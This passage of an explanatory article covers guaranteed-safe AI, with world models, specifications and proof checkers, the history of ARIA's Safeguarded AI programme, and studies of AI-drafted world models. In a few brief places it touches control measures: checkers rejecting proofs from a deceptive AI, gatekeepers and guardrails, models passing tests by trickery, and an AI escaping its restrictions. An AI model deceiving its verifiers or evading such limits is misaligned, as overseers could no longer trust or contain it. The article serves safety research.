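# Building guaranteed-safe AI: the research agenda, its milestones and its costs

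## What has to be built

Guaranteed-safe AI is an approach to AI safety in which an AI system may act only after a separate procedure has shown mathematically that its behaviour meets a formal safety requirement. The result holds within a mathematical model of the system's surroundings. Seventeen researchers, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, named the approach in May 2024 in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). The name covers a family of research agendas that several of them had already proposed separately. The largest effort to build the tools this approach needs is the Safeguarded AI programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

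Aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices have to pass rigorous safety certification, which is the precedent for guaranteed-safe AI. AI companies have relied on testing instead. Before releasing a model, they ask it many questions and have skilled people try to provoke it into bad behaviour. Such tests can find faults but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. Test results are also less reliable when conditions change. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without trouble probably fails less than once in a million miles on the same roads, but that figure may not hold if other drivers become more aggressive around it.

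### Three components and a definition

The approach has three components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A *safety specification* is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, often an upper limit on the probability of a harmful one. A *verifier* is the procedure that establishes that the system meets its specification relative to the world model, with a stated strength of guarantee.

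The world model is necessary because harm happens outside the computer. An engineer can prove some things about a program from its inputs and outputs alone, for instance that it never sends a command outside a permitted range. But proving that a command won't hurt anyone requires a description of its effects. That description needs only enough detail for the specification and the setting in which the system works.

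Dalrymple and colleagues call a system guaranteed safe if it has a quantitative safety guarantee produced by a specification, a verifier and a world model, each of which must meet a condition. The specification must encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The world model must cover every potential future effect that matters to the specification, erring where feasible on the side of including too much.

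The condition on verifiers is looser than the word "guaranteed" implies. A formal proof qualifies, and so does a proven upper limit on the probability of failure. An estimate that would reach the right answer only with unlimited computing time can also qualify, so a buyer or regulator can't learn much from the label alone.

The same definition can be written in symbols. The policy π is the rule by which the system picks an action from what it has observed and done so far. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. The specification ψ gives each pair of policy and model a value ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, such as a probability of harm. The verifier V computes or estimates that value, and its output V(π, m) may be a range. The system is guaranteed safe when V(π, m) lies in a permissible set, such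 as all values below one in a million.

The model returns a set of distributions because some uncertainty can't be assigned probabilities. For this kind of uncertainty, which researchers call nondeterminism, the model lists the possibilities, and a proof must hold for every one of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way because they doubt that anyone can model people both accurately and intelligibly.

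### A vaccine store

A refrigerated vaccine store that must stay between 2 and 8 °C can serve as an invented example. It is simplified but plausible, because Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the ARIA programme's plan as revised in May 2026, lists vaccine supply chains among the possible applications.

Let x be the temperature's deviation from 5 °C, divided by 3. Then x is 0 at 5 °C, 1 at 8 °C and −1 at 2 °C, and the store is unsafe whenever |x| is at least 1. An AI controller adjusts the cooling every hour, with this result:

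x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + w

Here w is random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, which is 0.3 °C. The controller halves the deviation each hour, and the noise represents disturbances it doesn't account for, such as a warm delivery. If the store is at 6.5 °C now, its expected temperature an hour later is 5.75 °C. In the long run the correction and the noise balance out, and the standard deviation of x settles at 0.1/√(1 − 0.5²), or about 0.115. The temperature then has a standard deviation of roughly 0.35 °C around 5 °C.

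The equation is the world model with the controller included. A suitable specification would cap the probability that |x| reaches 1 at any hour during a stated period. The verifier is any procedure that establishes that the cap holds.

The equation does not include power cuts, so a proof about it covers only a store that has electricity. The vaccine can spoil in a blackout even if the proof contains no errors. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for this kind of gap. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a specification proved for n steps of the model should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand per hour, a flawless proof about a week of 168 hours supports a confidence of only about 0.85. Raising that figure would require a better model, because the proof is already flawless.

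Critics can turn this into a general objection that the world is too complicated for any adequate model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a fair reply, because engineers can debate an explicit assumption and measure whether it holds, but the assumption may still be false.

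### Finding a proof and checking it

A formal proof is a series of steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A program can check a proof by going through the steps once and confirming that each obeys a rule. Finding a proof is harder, because many steps are possible at every point and most don't lead to a proof. If ten steps are plausible at each point, a twenty-step proof is one of 10²⁰ candidates.

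Finding out by hand whether 8,633 is prime takes a while, but anyone given the factors 89 and 97 can quickly multiply them and see that it is not. The pair of factors is a *certificate*, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check, and whose validity implies the property claimed.

Dalrymple (2024) built on this asymmetry in *Safeguarded AI*, the first version of the programme's plan. He wanted black-box AI systems to do the hard work of searching for proofs without any loss of confidence in the results. A *proof checker* makes this possible. It is a small program that accepts or rejects a formal proof regardless of who or what wrote it. If the AI blunders or tries to deceive, the checker rejects the proof, and only computing time is wasted. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, put such a checker at a few hundred lines of human-written code. People need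 to understand the specification and the checker, they argue, but never need to read the proof or understand the AI system.

Their account leaves out the world model, which people also have to understand. A checker will accept a valid proof that the store is safe even if the proof assumes the power never fails. The model, the specification and the checker form the *trust base*, everything that must be right for a guarantee to hold and that no proof covers. Ammann expects the trust base to increasingly consist of specifications and assumptions as AI does more of the proving, and wants people to focus on these.

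Even if a proof would be quick to check, it may not exist, or an AI system may be unable to find it. Dalrymple called the feasibility of the scheme uncertain and planned a weaker alternative alongside it, in which the "certificate" would be a record of a run of a randomised procedure whose result provably approaches the right answer or is probably close to it. A checker would confirm that the random numbers came from a verifiable public source and that the record is valid. This would still keep an untrusted AI from inventing its results, but the checker would be confirming the quality of an estimate.

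### Yardsticks

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. World models run from level 0, no model at all, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. Specifications run from 0, none, to 7, a complete encoding of everything humans might want in any context. Verifiers run from 0, no quantitative guarantee, to 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. The scales are only rankings, and a high level on one does not make up for a low level on another. They are still useful as milestones, and Dalrymple's 2024 plan aimed for levels 2 to 4 for world models and 6 to 9 for verifiers.

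| Level | What it requires | What it would mean for the vaccine store |
|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which gives enough credence to specific models that people wrote | Software proposes many equations from the temperature logs, and rates the engineers' own equation as plausible |
| Model 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Refrigeration engineers examine the equation and its noise term and approve both |
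| Model 4 | A formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law | A proof that the equation allows every course the temperature could physically take |
| Verifier 6 | Probabilistic inference that would converge on the right answer if it ran forever | An estimate of the risk that improves with time, with an unknown error today |
| Verifier 7 | The same convergence, with a search that uses the system's internal workings to look first where failure is likeliest | The estimate begins with the conditions that the controller handles worst |
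| Verifier 8 | Convergence with a known bound on what remains unexplored after a finite run | An estimate with a stated margin of error |
| Verifier 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure | A proof that the risk is no higher than a stated figure |

In the row for model level 4, a *sound abstraction* is a simpler model that allows every behaviour of the detailed one, so a proof that the simpler model is safe also applies to the detailed one. Dalrymple and colleagues place models that engineers write by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. This fits poorly with their own definition, because few such models come with a proof from physics. Under that definition, the equation for the store reaches level 3 once experts have audited it. The store's specification belongs at level 3 of the specification scale, which covers hand-written statements of limited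 properties that are fairly easy to formalise.

The important step among verifiers is from level 7 to level 8, and Dalrymple and colleagues hold that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. The store shows why. In the long run the danger line at |x| = 1 lies almost nine standard deviations from the average, so a simulation that simply samples ordinary hours would practically never produce a breach, and its estimate of the risk would stay at zero for any feasible running time. The estimate would eventually converge on the true risk, but it gives no upper limit to a health authority that has to approve the store this year.

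### The deliverables

Reaching the upper levels for anything larger than a toy system requires six things: tools for building and validating world models, libraries of reusable model components, methods for eliciting specifications, methods for proving probability bounds, proof search that scales, and efficient proof checkers. Much of the detail comes from Dalrymple's plan and from ARIA's April 2024 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*.

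The modelling tools must let people who understand power grids or epidemics, but are not mathematicians, write down a model, revise it and compare it with incoming measurements. ARIA listed more than twenty existing kinds of model, from differential equations to Bayesian networks, that a single language should ideally cover. No such language existed in 2024, and researchers in one modelling tradition were often unfamiliar with the abstractions of another.

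Libraries matter because models have to connect. In Dalrymple's example, a lockdown changes the demand for electricity, so a model of an epidemic should fit together with a model of the grid. Parts also change, and if the owners of the vaccine store replace a compressor, they should not have to redo the whole analysis. There was no way to combine different kinds of models under version control so that a small change to one part would need only a small change to the proof.

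*Specification elicitation* means turning what experts and affected people want into formal statements, and checking that the statements match what those people meant. For the store, the temperature range is easy to specify, but somebody also has to decide what chance of spoilage is acceptable, and over what period. In 2024 the field lacked interfaces and procedures that let people without training in formal logic do this work, and ARIA (2025) was still seeking teams to build the interfaces. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification for AI agents, still lists the problem as open, because formal specifications need expert effort that does not scale across domains.

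Probability bounds are hardest for *stochastic hybrid systems*, which mix continuous change, discrete switching and chance. A more realistic vaccine store would be such a system, with a temperature that drifts, a compressor that switches on and off, and deliveries at random times. Mathematicians had several certificate techniques for bounding these probabilities, but no general proof system that could combine them and use approximations with certified errors. Dalrymple listed such a proof system among his plan's open questions.

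Proof search needed to be automated. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that strong guarantees required a great deal of highly specialised labour, even for relatively simple properties of software. Researchers had demonstrated separate parts of an AI system that would learn to translate mathematical statements into formal language and prove them, but nobody had combined them into a complete system.

Small checkers for mathematical proofs already existed, but not a fast one that accepted several kinds of certificate and could handle large neural networks. ARIA wanted the underlying language to support reasoning about the internal structure of a network with 10⁸ parameters. Speed has since become more important. Ammann complained in 2026 that existing proof software was designed for human users, whereas the programme now wants many AI agents to work in parallel on proofs that may be several orders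 of magnitude larger than any so far.

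## In what order proponents would do the work

The six deliverables depend on one another. A proof requires a model, the modelling language has to suit the proofs, and nobody knows which systems are worth modelling until users have described their problems. Proponents have had to choose where to start, and have changed their minds several times since 2022. Their reasons have mostly concerned AI companies, governments and the speed of AI progress, and rarely a result from the research itself.

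### Four hypotheses

Dalrymple published the first version of his plan in December 2022 under his online name, davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He wanted an AI system powerful enough to end the period in which dangerous AI could cause a global catastrophe, without posing that danger itself. People would build a world model from scientific data and collect the wishes of those affected. The AI would then plan within the model, and act only after that. He thought the plan would work if four hypotheses were true.

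*Scientific sufficiency* is the hypothesis that a world model can capture enough of the important dynamics while a group of people still understands all of it as well as they understand existing science. *Deontic sufficiency* concerns the specification. It is the hypothesis that an existential catastrophe is very unlikely if certain human-understandable features of the future all stay near zero, and that available technology can keep them there. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an April 2023 explanation by Kolly and Segerie that Dalrymple proofread, repeats his analogy for this: someone who knows nothing about music can still protect their hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels.

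The *model-checking feasibility* hypothesis is that a formally verified algorithm could put reliable bounds on what the AI will do. Other AI systems could speed up the search but could not affect its correctness. This had to become possible soon enough for a sufficiently strong group of developers to gain by switching. The last hypothesis, *time-bounded optimisation*, is that training can produce capable systems that stop after a set period. One method is to make the reward negative once the time is up, which gives the system a reason to shut down.

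davidad believed that if any hypothesis was false, people would find out before deployment, and the result would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is convincing for model checking, since a missing proof is obvious. It is less convincing for the two sufficiency hypotheses. If the vaccine store had no power cuts last year, a model that leaves out power cuts will fit last year's temperature logs perfectly. And no earlier data can reveal a danger that only the AI's own future actions would create. So the hypotheses about the model and the specification could fail without anyone noticing, and those are the parts that people would build first.

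### A roadmap aimed at AI companies

Kolly and Segerie added an annex, written largely by Dalrymple, that contains a four-stage roadmap. The roadmap describes how the work would proceed if it went as fast as possible.

| Stage | Date | Work | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Early research | Third quarter of 2023 | A mathematical framework for combining kinds of model; language models that write formal models or guide a model checker; a toy world based on the game *Super Mario*, then a model of a smart electricity grid | Interns and academic researchers |
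| 2. First industry projects | Fourth quarter of 2023 | Projects inside AI companies | Early results, and well-defined tasks that need a lot of computing power |
| 3. Company commitments | Late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028 | A formal arrangement in which AI companies jointly increase their investment | Respected insiders, a position paper with famous signatories, introductions to chief executives, and a worked-out method of bargaining |
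| 4. International consortium | By 2029, with planning from 2024 | Joint construction of the full system | Enough progress that people who want faster AI would not see the plan as a slowdown |

Only stage 1, which is scheduled to take three months, is mainly technical. The roadmap calls stage 3 "the critical thing". Kolly and Segerie expected the approach to be slow and expensive, and thought that the major companies would have to agree to stop building larger models for at least a year. A company that stopped alone would fall behind, so the early research had to be credible enough to persuade the companies to commit together.

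One of the first projects would replace the hand-written rules of thumb that determine where a model checker looks next as it searches a model's possible behaviours for violations of a specification. Researchers would record what these rules choose on many problems and train a language model to make the same choices. They would then train it further by rewarding it for solving problems, with larger rewards for faster solutions.

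Before going deep into the plan, Kolly and Segerie wanted to find out whether a single mathematical framework could accommodate very different kinds of models, and whether anyone could compute with infra-Bayesianism, a theory for representing uncertainty as sets of probability distributions and planning for the worst of them. As far as they knew, nobody had run a simulation based on it. Neither question depended on the rest of the plan, so a negative answer would take little work to reach. The annex also mentions the "natural intermediary step" of scaling up the methods behind formally verified software such as seL4, the core of an operating system. Three years later, ARIA made verified software its first application.

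Some readers wanted prototypes sooner. One reviewer of the post doubted that anyone could build a provably safe robot factory this way, and proposed building minimal prototypes of the most doubtful parts early because the reviewer expected them to fail. In a later review, one of the post's two authors also named the lack of prototypes as their main concern. But a prototype has to be well defined, and a reader who had studied infra-Bayesianism for half a year could not work out what an infra-Bayesian *Super Mario* was supposed to be.

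Dalrymple had meanwhile helped write a plan that did start small. *Roadmap for a collaborative prototype of an Open Agency Architecture* (Turan, Collins and colleagues, May 2023) proposed to begin with tools for institutional decisions such as participatory budgeting. The formal part of such a problem is simple. A decision gives each of a finite set of proposals an amount of zero or more, and the amounts together can't exceed the total budget. In the simplest version, the world model is a council of experts who write down what they think each decision would lead to. Participants say which features of the outcome they care about, and a bargaining formula picks a compromise.

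These tools would not need AI of near-human ability, separate groups could work on the parts in parallel, and real users would give feedback early. Turan and colleagues also thought that companies would not accept a costly safety method until someone had shown it was feasible. But a council of experts is a very weak test of the approach's difficult claims. The roadmap mostly leaves model checking and simulation to other projects, so a successful budgeting tool would have shown that people can state their preferences formally, but it would have provided little evidence about proving that an AI system is safe.

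### The programme planned in 2024

ARIA then appointed Dalrymple to run the Safeguarded AI programme, which gave his plan a budget. ARIA's 2024 thesis divides the work into three tracks, each meant to refute a sceptical claim.

The *tooling track*, then called Scaffolding, would answer sceptics who say that nobody can put real-world safety into a formal specification. It would produce a tool that lets experts who aren't mathematicians write models and specifications of their own systems. The *machine-learning track* would answer the objection that, even with a specification, it would not be economically competitive to train an AI system that provably meets it. Working only in simulation, it would train a controller for an important complex system, prove probability bounds for it, and show that it performed better and coped better with adverse events than controllers without such proofs. The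 *applications track* would answer the objection that, even if all that worked, nobody would use such systems because the economy would simply adopt mainstream AI. It was to end with an organisation running one in production.

ARIA kept the political aim of the 2023 roadmap. It wanted to show that a *gatekeeper*, a safeguard that keeps an AI agent within verified limits, was practical for valuable work. The demonstrations were meant to persuade companies and countries that this path could make superhuman AI safe to use in under 15 years and would deliver more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. According to a simple game-theoretic model in the thesis, they would have reason to cooperate if they believed both.

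ARIA planned to fund the theory first, because the software platform would implement it. The first version of the thesis put applications last. After feedback that the tools might not suit any real use, ARIA moved an initial applications phase to second place, so that users' needs could shape the tools. In this phase, ARIA paid for small projects to study users' requirements, find data and draft models by hand. ARIA reports that one team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people working in biopharmaceutical supply chains. Machine learning was to come third, followed by the platform, its user interfaces, and research on how affected people should set acceptable risks.

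ARIA published the calls in a slightly different order. The call for the platform and interfaces came out on 11 February 2025, and the first machine-learning call followed on 2 April.

The machine-learning track had four objectives, which are easiest to see on the vaccine store:

- *World-modelling* systems would translate between ordinary and formal language and help engineers to describe the store, for example by turning temperature logs and technical drawings into candidate equations.
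- *Coherent reasoning* systems would answer questions about the model without contradicting themselves, such as how likely the store is to pass 8 °C if a delivery arrives on a hot afternoon. Exact answers can take too long to compute, so neural networks would approximate them or guide an exact method.
- *Safety guarantee* systems would check whether a plan meets the specification, at levels 7 to 9 on the verifier scale. Coherent reasoning alone reaches level 6.
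- *Policy training* would produce controllers that work well in normal conditions and that the other systems can certify. Each would have a backup that performs worse but is safe in a wider range of conditions. If the verifier can't approve the AI's next cooling command, an ordinary thermostat might take over.

During training, the verifier could also block unsafe actions, so that the controller never practises them, or find cases where the controller fails and add these to the training data.

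ARIA wanted a single UK institution to pursue all four objectives under strict security, because the same methods could make AI easier to misuse. In June 2025 ARIA invited bids for a grant of £18m to a non-profit, which also had to find at least £3.6m elsewhere. The call includes a timetable for the other tracks:

- By May 2026 the machine-learning organisation would approve the first requirements for the platform and interfaces.
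- In July 2026 ARIA would narrow the applications to between two and four areas.
- In September 2026 the theorists would hand over a full definition of the languages for models, specifications and proofs.
- In August or September 2027 the developers would finish the platform and pass its maintenance to the machine-learning organisation.
- By the end of 2027 the applications teams would deliver products or real pilot deployments.

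The timetable left little room for delay. The applications teams would have had the finished platform for only three or four months before their own deadline, so they would have had to build mostly on prototypes. It also relied heavily on the machine-learning organisation, which would approve the requirements at the start and look after the code at the end.

### Cancelling the machine-learning award

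That organisation was never created. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, Dalrymple says he cancelled the award because he now thought general models would soon do much of the work it was meant to fund. Over the previous year, every leading AI model had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, were consistent with this.

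Dalrymple says he hadn't considered stopping until he told colleagues he would probably reject every applicant. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop immediately, and the chief executive agreed. ARIA moved the £18m to the tooling track. Dalrymple thinks AI companies could use the open-source tools to train their own models, because a proof checker gives feedback that a model can't easily cheat. A proof has to cover every case, including those where a program that passed its tests by luck or trickery would fail.

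The evidence supports some parts of this decision better than others. The METR graph that ARIA shows with the interview covers only software tasks. Companies have strong commercial reasons to improve their AI models at programming, and that skill probably carries over to writing formal models. It is less obvious that the AI models would also learn to meet the last two objectives of the cancelled track, bounding the probability that a power grid fails and training controllers that are easy to certify, since few customers ask for either.

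### Cybersecurity first

ARIA changed the applications track next. In a 2026 notice, it dropped the planned second call for applications to physical systems but let existing projects run to completion. The original idea was to show companies a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. This assumed that companies might keep the most dangerous models off the open market, and ARIA concluded from AI progress that the assumption was wrong. A gatekeeper protects people only from AI systems that run behind it. If attackers can use dangerous models without one, it makes more sense to strengthen their likely targets.

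Nora Ammann, previously the programme's technical specialist, succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser. In ARIA's thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for the new direction. AI has progressed unexpectedly fast, and timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. She offers the second reason as a judgement and does not say what would reverse it. The change of direction is large because the 2024 plan relied on cooperation between companies and countries.

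The new plan has two tracks, tooling and applications. Tooling comes first, and is now meant for many AI agents that work on models and proofs in parallel while a small human team directs and audits them. Applications start with cybersecurity and expand as the tools improve, first to distributed software, then to software verified together with its hardware, and eventually to physical systems such as energy and transport. Scientific models for fields like epidemiology are a further goal.

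ARIA's £20m call for cybersecurity projects, also from May 2026, explains why software should come first. An attack over a network can only send bits to code running on hardware, so the ways in are limited and, in principle, people can describe all of them. If a proof shows that the code can do only what its specification allows, the attacker has no weakness left to find. The world model is also much easier to build for software, because it describes a processor and a programming language, both of which people designed. A model of the vaccine store also has to allow for the weather and for staff who leave the door open.

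HACMS, a US military research programme that ran from 2012 to 2017, set a precedent by producing verified flight-control software that expert attackers could not break. The obstacle was the labour that verification required. Ammann (2026) notes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4 took about 27 person-years, and she expects AI to do this kind of work far faster. Dalrymple had also argued that results come sooner in information technology, which matters if AI is about to change society quickly.

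Even here the model is not simple, because manufacturers usually describe a processor's behavior in documents hundreds of pages long, and the ambiguities come to light when two implementations behave differently. ARIA's argument also leaves out attacks that trick employees, exploit badly configured systems or tamper with suppliers. ARIA estimates that the attacks its argument does cover account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. Ammann herself says that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system remains hard.

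ARIA no longer fixes most targets in advance. Teams work in eight-week cycles: six weeks to build and verify a component, one for an independent team to attack it, and one to review the results and choose the next target. This suits a field where AI changes what is feasible every few months. By November 2026, ARIA was accepting proposals on a rolling basis.

In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed several of the earlier theory projects as closed, including one led by Vanessa Kosoy, a co-creator of infra-Bayesianism. Others, such as a project on certificates that put bounds on probabilities, were still active. ARIA has no machine-learning organisation to maintain the platform after 2027, so it now counts the platform's long-term upkeep among the programme's open questions.

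### Other starting points

Tegmark, Omohundro, Szegedy and Bengio all signed the 2024 paper that named guaranteed-safe AI, but their own proposals start in different places.

Tegmark and Omohundro would begin with simple hardware and software that people can prove things about now. Their 2023 paper proposes work on automated program verification, tamper detection and trustworthy sensors, as well as chips that operate only in a permitted place or for a limited time. ARIA's new order is similar. The main difference is that ARIA starts by protecting existing software from attackers, while Tegmark and Omohundro also want hardware that limits what AI systems can do. Their order would be better if the greatest danger came from a powerful AI trying to escape its restrictions, because software limits are of little use if the hardware running them can't be trusted.

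Christian Szegedy, a computer scientist who has led research on AI for mathematics, would start with a training loop. In a 2020 paper, *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, he proposed an AI system that translates ordinary mathematical texts into formal language and tries to prove the results, learning from its successes at both. There is plenty of mathematical text to practise on, and a checker can verify each proof without human help. World models and safety specifications would come later, once the system could reason well. The risk is that skill in mathematics may not help much with the vaccine store, where much of the difficulty is getting the equation right.

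Bengio would start by having a machine learn the world model. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. It would generate theories that explain its observations, weigh them by Bayesian probability, and answer questions using all the plausible ones. It could then act as a guardrail by estimating the chance that another AI's action would cause harm and blocking the action if the chance was too high. People would not have to write a detailed model of the world first, but they would have to trust an estimate whose error may be unknown. Dalrymple's plan would include more human auditing of the model and aim for stronger bounds where possible.

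### Evidence that could decide between them

Before it cancelled the award, ARIA asked applicants to choose a measure of progress for each of the four objectives, test off-the-shelf AI tools on it, and forecast how the scores would change over two years, allowing for general progress in AI. Somebody could still run those tests, and they would be a good way to judge the cancellation. If general models improve at bounding risks in physical systems about as fast as they improve at programming, ARIA was right to save the £18m. If they improve only at programming, the specialised work was probably what most needed public money.

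The attackers' reports from ARIA's eight-week cycles will also help in choosing an order, especially by showing how each successful attack worked. If attackers exploited a false assumption or a missing requirement, that would suggest putting specifications and models first. If they got in through a faulty proof checker or the hardware, that would favour Tegmark and Omohundro's emphasis on the foundations. A long run without successful attacks would support starting with software, provided that the components were ones people use.

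Bengio's order could be tested by comparing learned models with engineers' models. Both kinds could predict how a refrigerated store would behave in conditions absent from the data, such as a heatwave or a failing compressor. The relevant measures for safety are how often the real temperature falls outside the range each model allows and how wide that range is, since a model could avoid errors by allowing every temperature. If the learned models did better, it would be hard to justify spending years on modelling languages before training such models.

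None of this would test the largest assumption in ARIA's current order of work, that success with software carries over to physical systems. The best evidence would be a complete physical example, with a specification from its users, an audited model, a proven bound and a working controller. It could start as small as the vaccine store. ARIA's 2024 thesis called for applications in which the same problem comes in several sizes, from almost trivial to far beyond current methods. That would let a team measure how much human and computing effort each size takes. If the effort rises much faster than the size of the system, the physical problems need research now, and waiting for better software tools would only postpone it.

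## Building and validating a world model

Modellers start from the safety specification, which determines what the world model has to describe. They then collect data and published models, have an AI draft the world model as a program, and fit it to the data. Next, they ask experts to audit the model and test it on data they held back. Once the system is running, they keep checking whether the model's assumptions still hold. If any step fails, they may have to return to an earlier one.

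### Deciding what the model must contain

The specification for the vaccine store limits the air temperature, so the model needs to include only that temperature and whatever changes it. If the health authority cared about the vaccine's potency instead, the model would also need to include the temperature inside the vials, which lags behind the air, and the time each vial has spent too warm. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a coarser model can make specifications easier to write and proofs easier to find, but may predict less accurately.

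The model's boundary is harder to get right than its level of detail. One way to draw the boundary is to list the ways the store could leave its range and trace each one back to its causes, such as a failing compressor, a power cut or an open door. Safety engineers call the resulting diagram a fault tree. Each cause then goes either into the model or onto a list of assumptions that somebody has to check. A forgotten cause is very hard to notice, as the power cut example showed.

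Parts of the model can differ in rigour, with a precise physical model for the compressor and a crude one for the staff. For the staff, the modellers must choose between probability and nondeterminism, and the choice can change the result greatly. Suppose that an open door can raise the temperature by up to 0.9 °C in an hour, or 0.3 in units of x. A probabilistic model might assume that staff leave the door open in 1% of hours, at random. That keeps the calculated risk low, but the 1% figure may be wrong on the day of a big delivery.

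A nondeterministic model allows the door to be open in any hour. In the worst case, the door is always open and the average temperature settles at 6.8 °C, where the extra heat balances the cooling. The upper limit is then about 3.5 standard deviations away, and the chance of exceeding it in a given hour is about 1 in 3,800. With the door shut, the chance of being outside the range is below 1 in 10¹⁷. A sensible compromise is to fit an alarm that limits how long the door can stay open, and to include in the model every pattern of door opening that the alarm permits.

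### Drafting the model

The world model of the store would draw on temperature logs, the compressor's data sheet and published equations for heat flow. In 2024, ARIA planned to have AI systems extract data from spreadsheets and charts, suggest corrections where the data conflict, and extract mathematical models from scientific papers. Even accurate logs can leave out heatwaves if they come from a mild year.

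People can write the model by hand, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect this to give the best understanding of its assumptions. They doubt that it is always possible for systems that involve human users, economies or ecosystems. People can also train a neural network to predict what happens next, but such networks are hard to interpret and can give wrong predictions high confidence in unfamiliar conditions.

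A middle option is for a language model to write a *probabilistic program*, a program that includes random choices. For the store, the program could be a few lines long. It would pick a cooling factor and a noise level from plausible ranges, then repeatedly multiply the deviation by the factor and add noise. Running the program simulates the store, and inference software can work backwards from the logs to the factors and noise levels that probably produced them.

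In recent experiments, world models drafted by AI usually ran but were often wrong. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five language models could turn written descriptions into formal models that set out the participants, states, actions and probabilities. In the best-controlled part, each language model formalised nine simple games three times, and the researchers compared the 135 results with their own reference models. Of these results, 134 ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The average score was 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards reproducing the reference's structure and penalises additions.

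In the games, the language models mostly added things. Claude Opus 5 added extra bid levels to one game, although the case explicitly excluded them, and ended up with 101 states. In more open-ended situations, most of the language models left things out instead. They also differed in whether they included chance. Claude Opus 5 included random events in 10 of the 11 situations, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1. This difference is serious for a safety guarantee, because a world model without chance can only give a probability of harm of 0 or 1 unless someone adds uncertainty elsewhere.

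These scores probably understate what AI can do, because the researchers switched off the language models' reasoning for the games and used a measure that can penalise a correct draft for being more detailed than the reference. But newer systems have a related weakness. *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which tested models including GPT-6 Astra on simulated three-dimensional worlds, found that they produced a correct starting state much more reliably than correct behaviour afterwards. Progress can also be fast from a low base. *Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had language models write a runnable copy of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The system predicted the next state correctly 48.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for an earlier method, but that is still far too inaccurate for a safety proof.

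### Fitting one model or several

Language models seem to be more useful for suggesting equations than for choosing the numbers in them. Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, tested this on four sets of simulated scientific problems, including enzyme reactions and altered laws of physics. For each problem they used 20 random observations and 12 candidate equations, one of which was correct. They then moved the work step by step from Claude Opus 5.5 to a numerical method that fits each equation and scores how well it explains the data.

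| Division of work | Prediction error (direct prediction = 1) | Correct equation chosen |
|---|---|---|
| The language model predicts directly | 1.00 | – |
| The language model chooses an equation and its numbers | 0.61 | 79.3% |
| The language model chooses the equation, the numerical method fits it | 0.37 | 79.3% |
| The numerical method chooses and fits the equation | 0.21 | 84.8% |

On one of the four sets, BoxingGym, the language model chose the correct equation only 18.5% of the time. Fitting its choices numerically then gave an error of 1.39, which was worse than using no equation at all. Careful fitting therefore can't make up for a wrong equation, and in real modelling there is no guarantee that the right one is among the candidates. In the full version of the method, the language model is shown where the current equations fail and proposes new ones. This version had the lowest final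 error on all four sets, but all of the tests were simulations.

Small errors in a model's numbers can matter a great deal for safety. If the noise in the store has a standard deviation of 0.15 instead of 0.1, ordinary predictions get only slightly worse. But the long-run chance of being outside the range in a given hour rises from about 5 in 10¹⁸ to about 8 in 10⁹, more than a billion times higher. Both figures assume that the noise follows a normal distribution even at values far beyond any reading in the logs.

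Often several equations fit the logs about equally well, and keeping only the best one can hide a danger. Suppose that, given the logs, a model in which the vaccine is practically safe gets 95% of the weight. The other 5% goes to a model in which the compressor works poorly in hot weather and the vaccine has a 10% chance of spoiling. The average risk is 0.5%, but the first model alone would put it near zero. *Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) automates the averaging. A language model writes many probabilistic programs from one informal description, and the software fits each program and weights its answers. A stricter verifier could require the specification to hold in every model with substantial weight.

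Keeping several models also shows where the data can't distinguish between them. Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, removed a hormone mechanism from an established kidney model and had a language model propose replacements. With measurements at only five times on each of four diets, nearly all the weight went to mechanisms similar to the original. For ten recordings of real neurons, the data supported adding a slow potassium current, but several combinations with a second current remained plausible. A version of their method that followed a single model fitted the data somewhat better in all three systems they tried, so the benefit of many models was the information about uncertainty. That information is incomplete, because the weights cover only models that a person or an AI has proposed.

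### Auditing and testing

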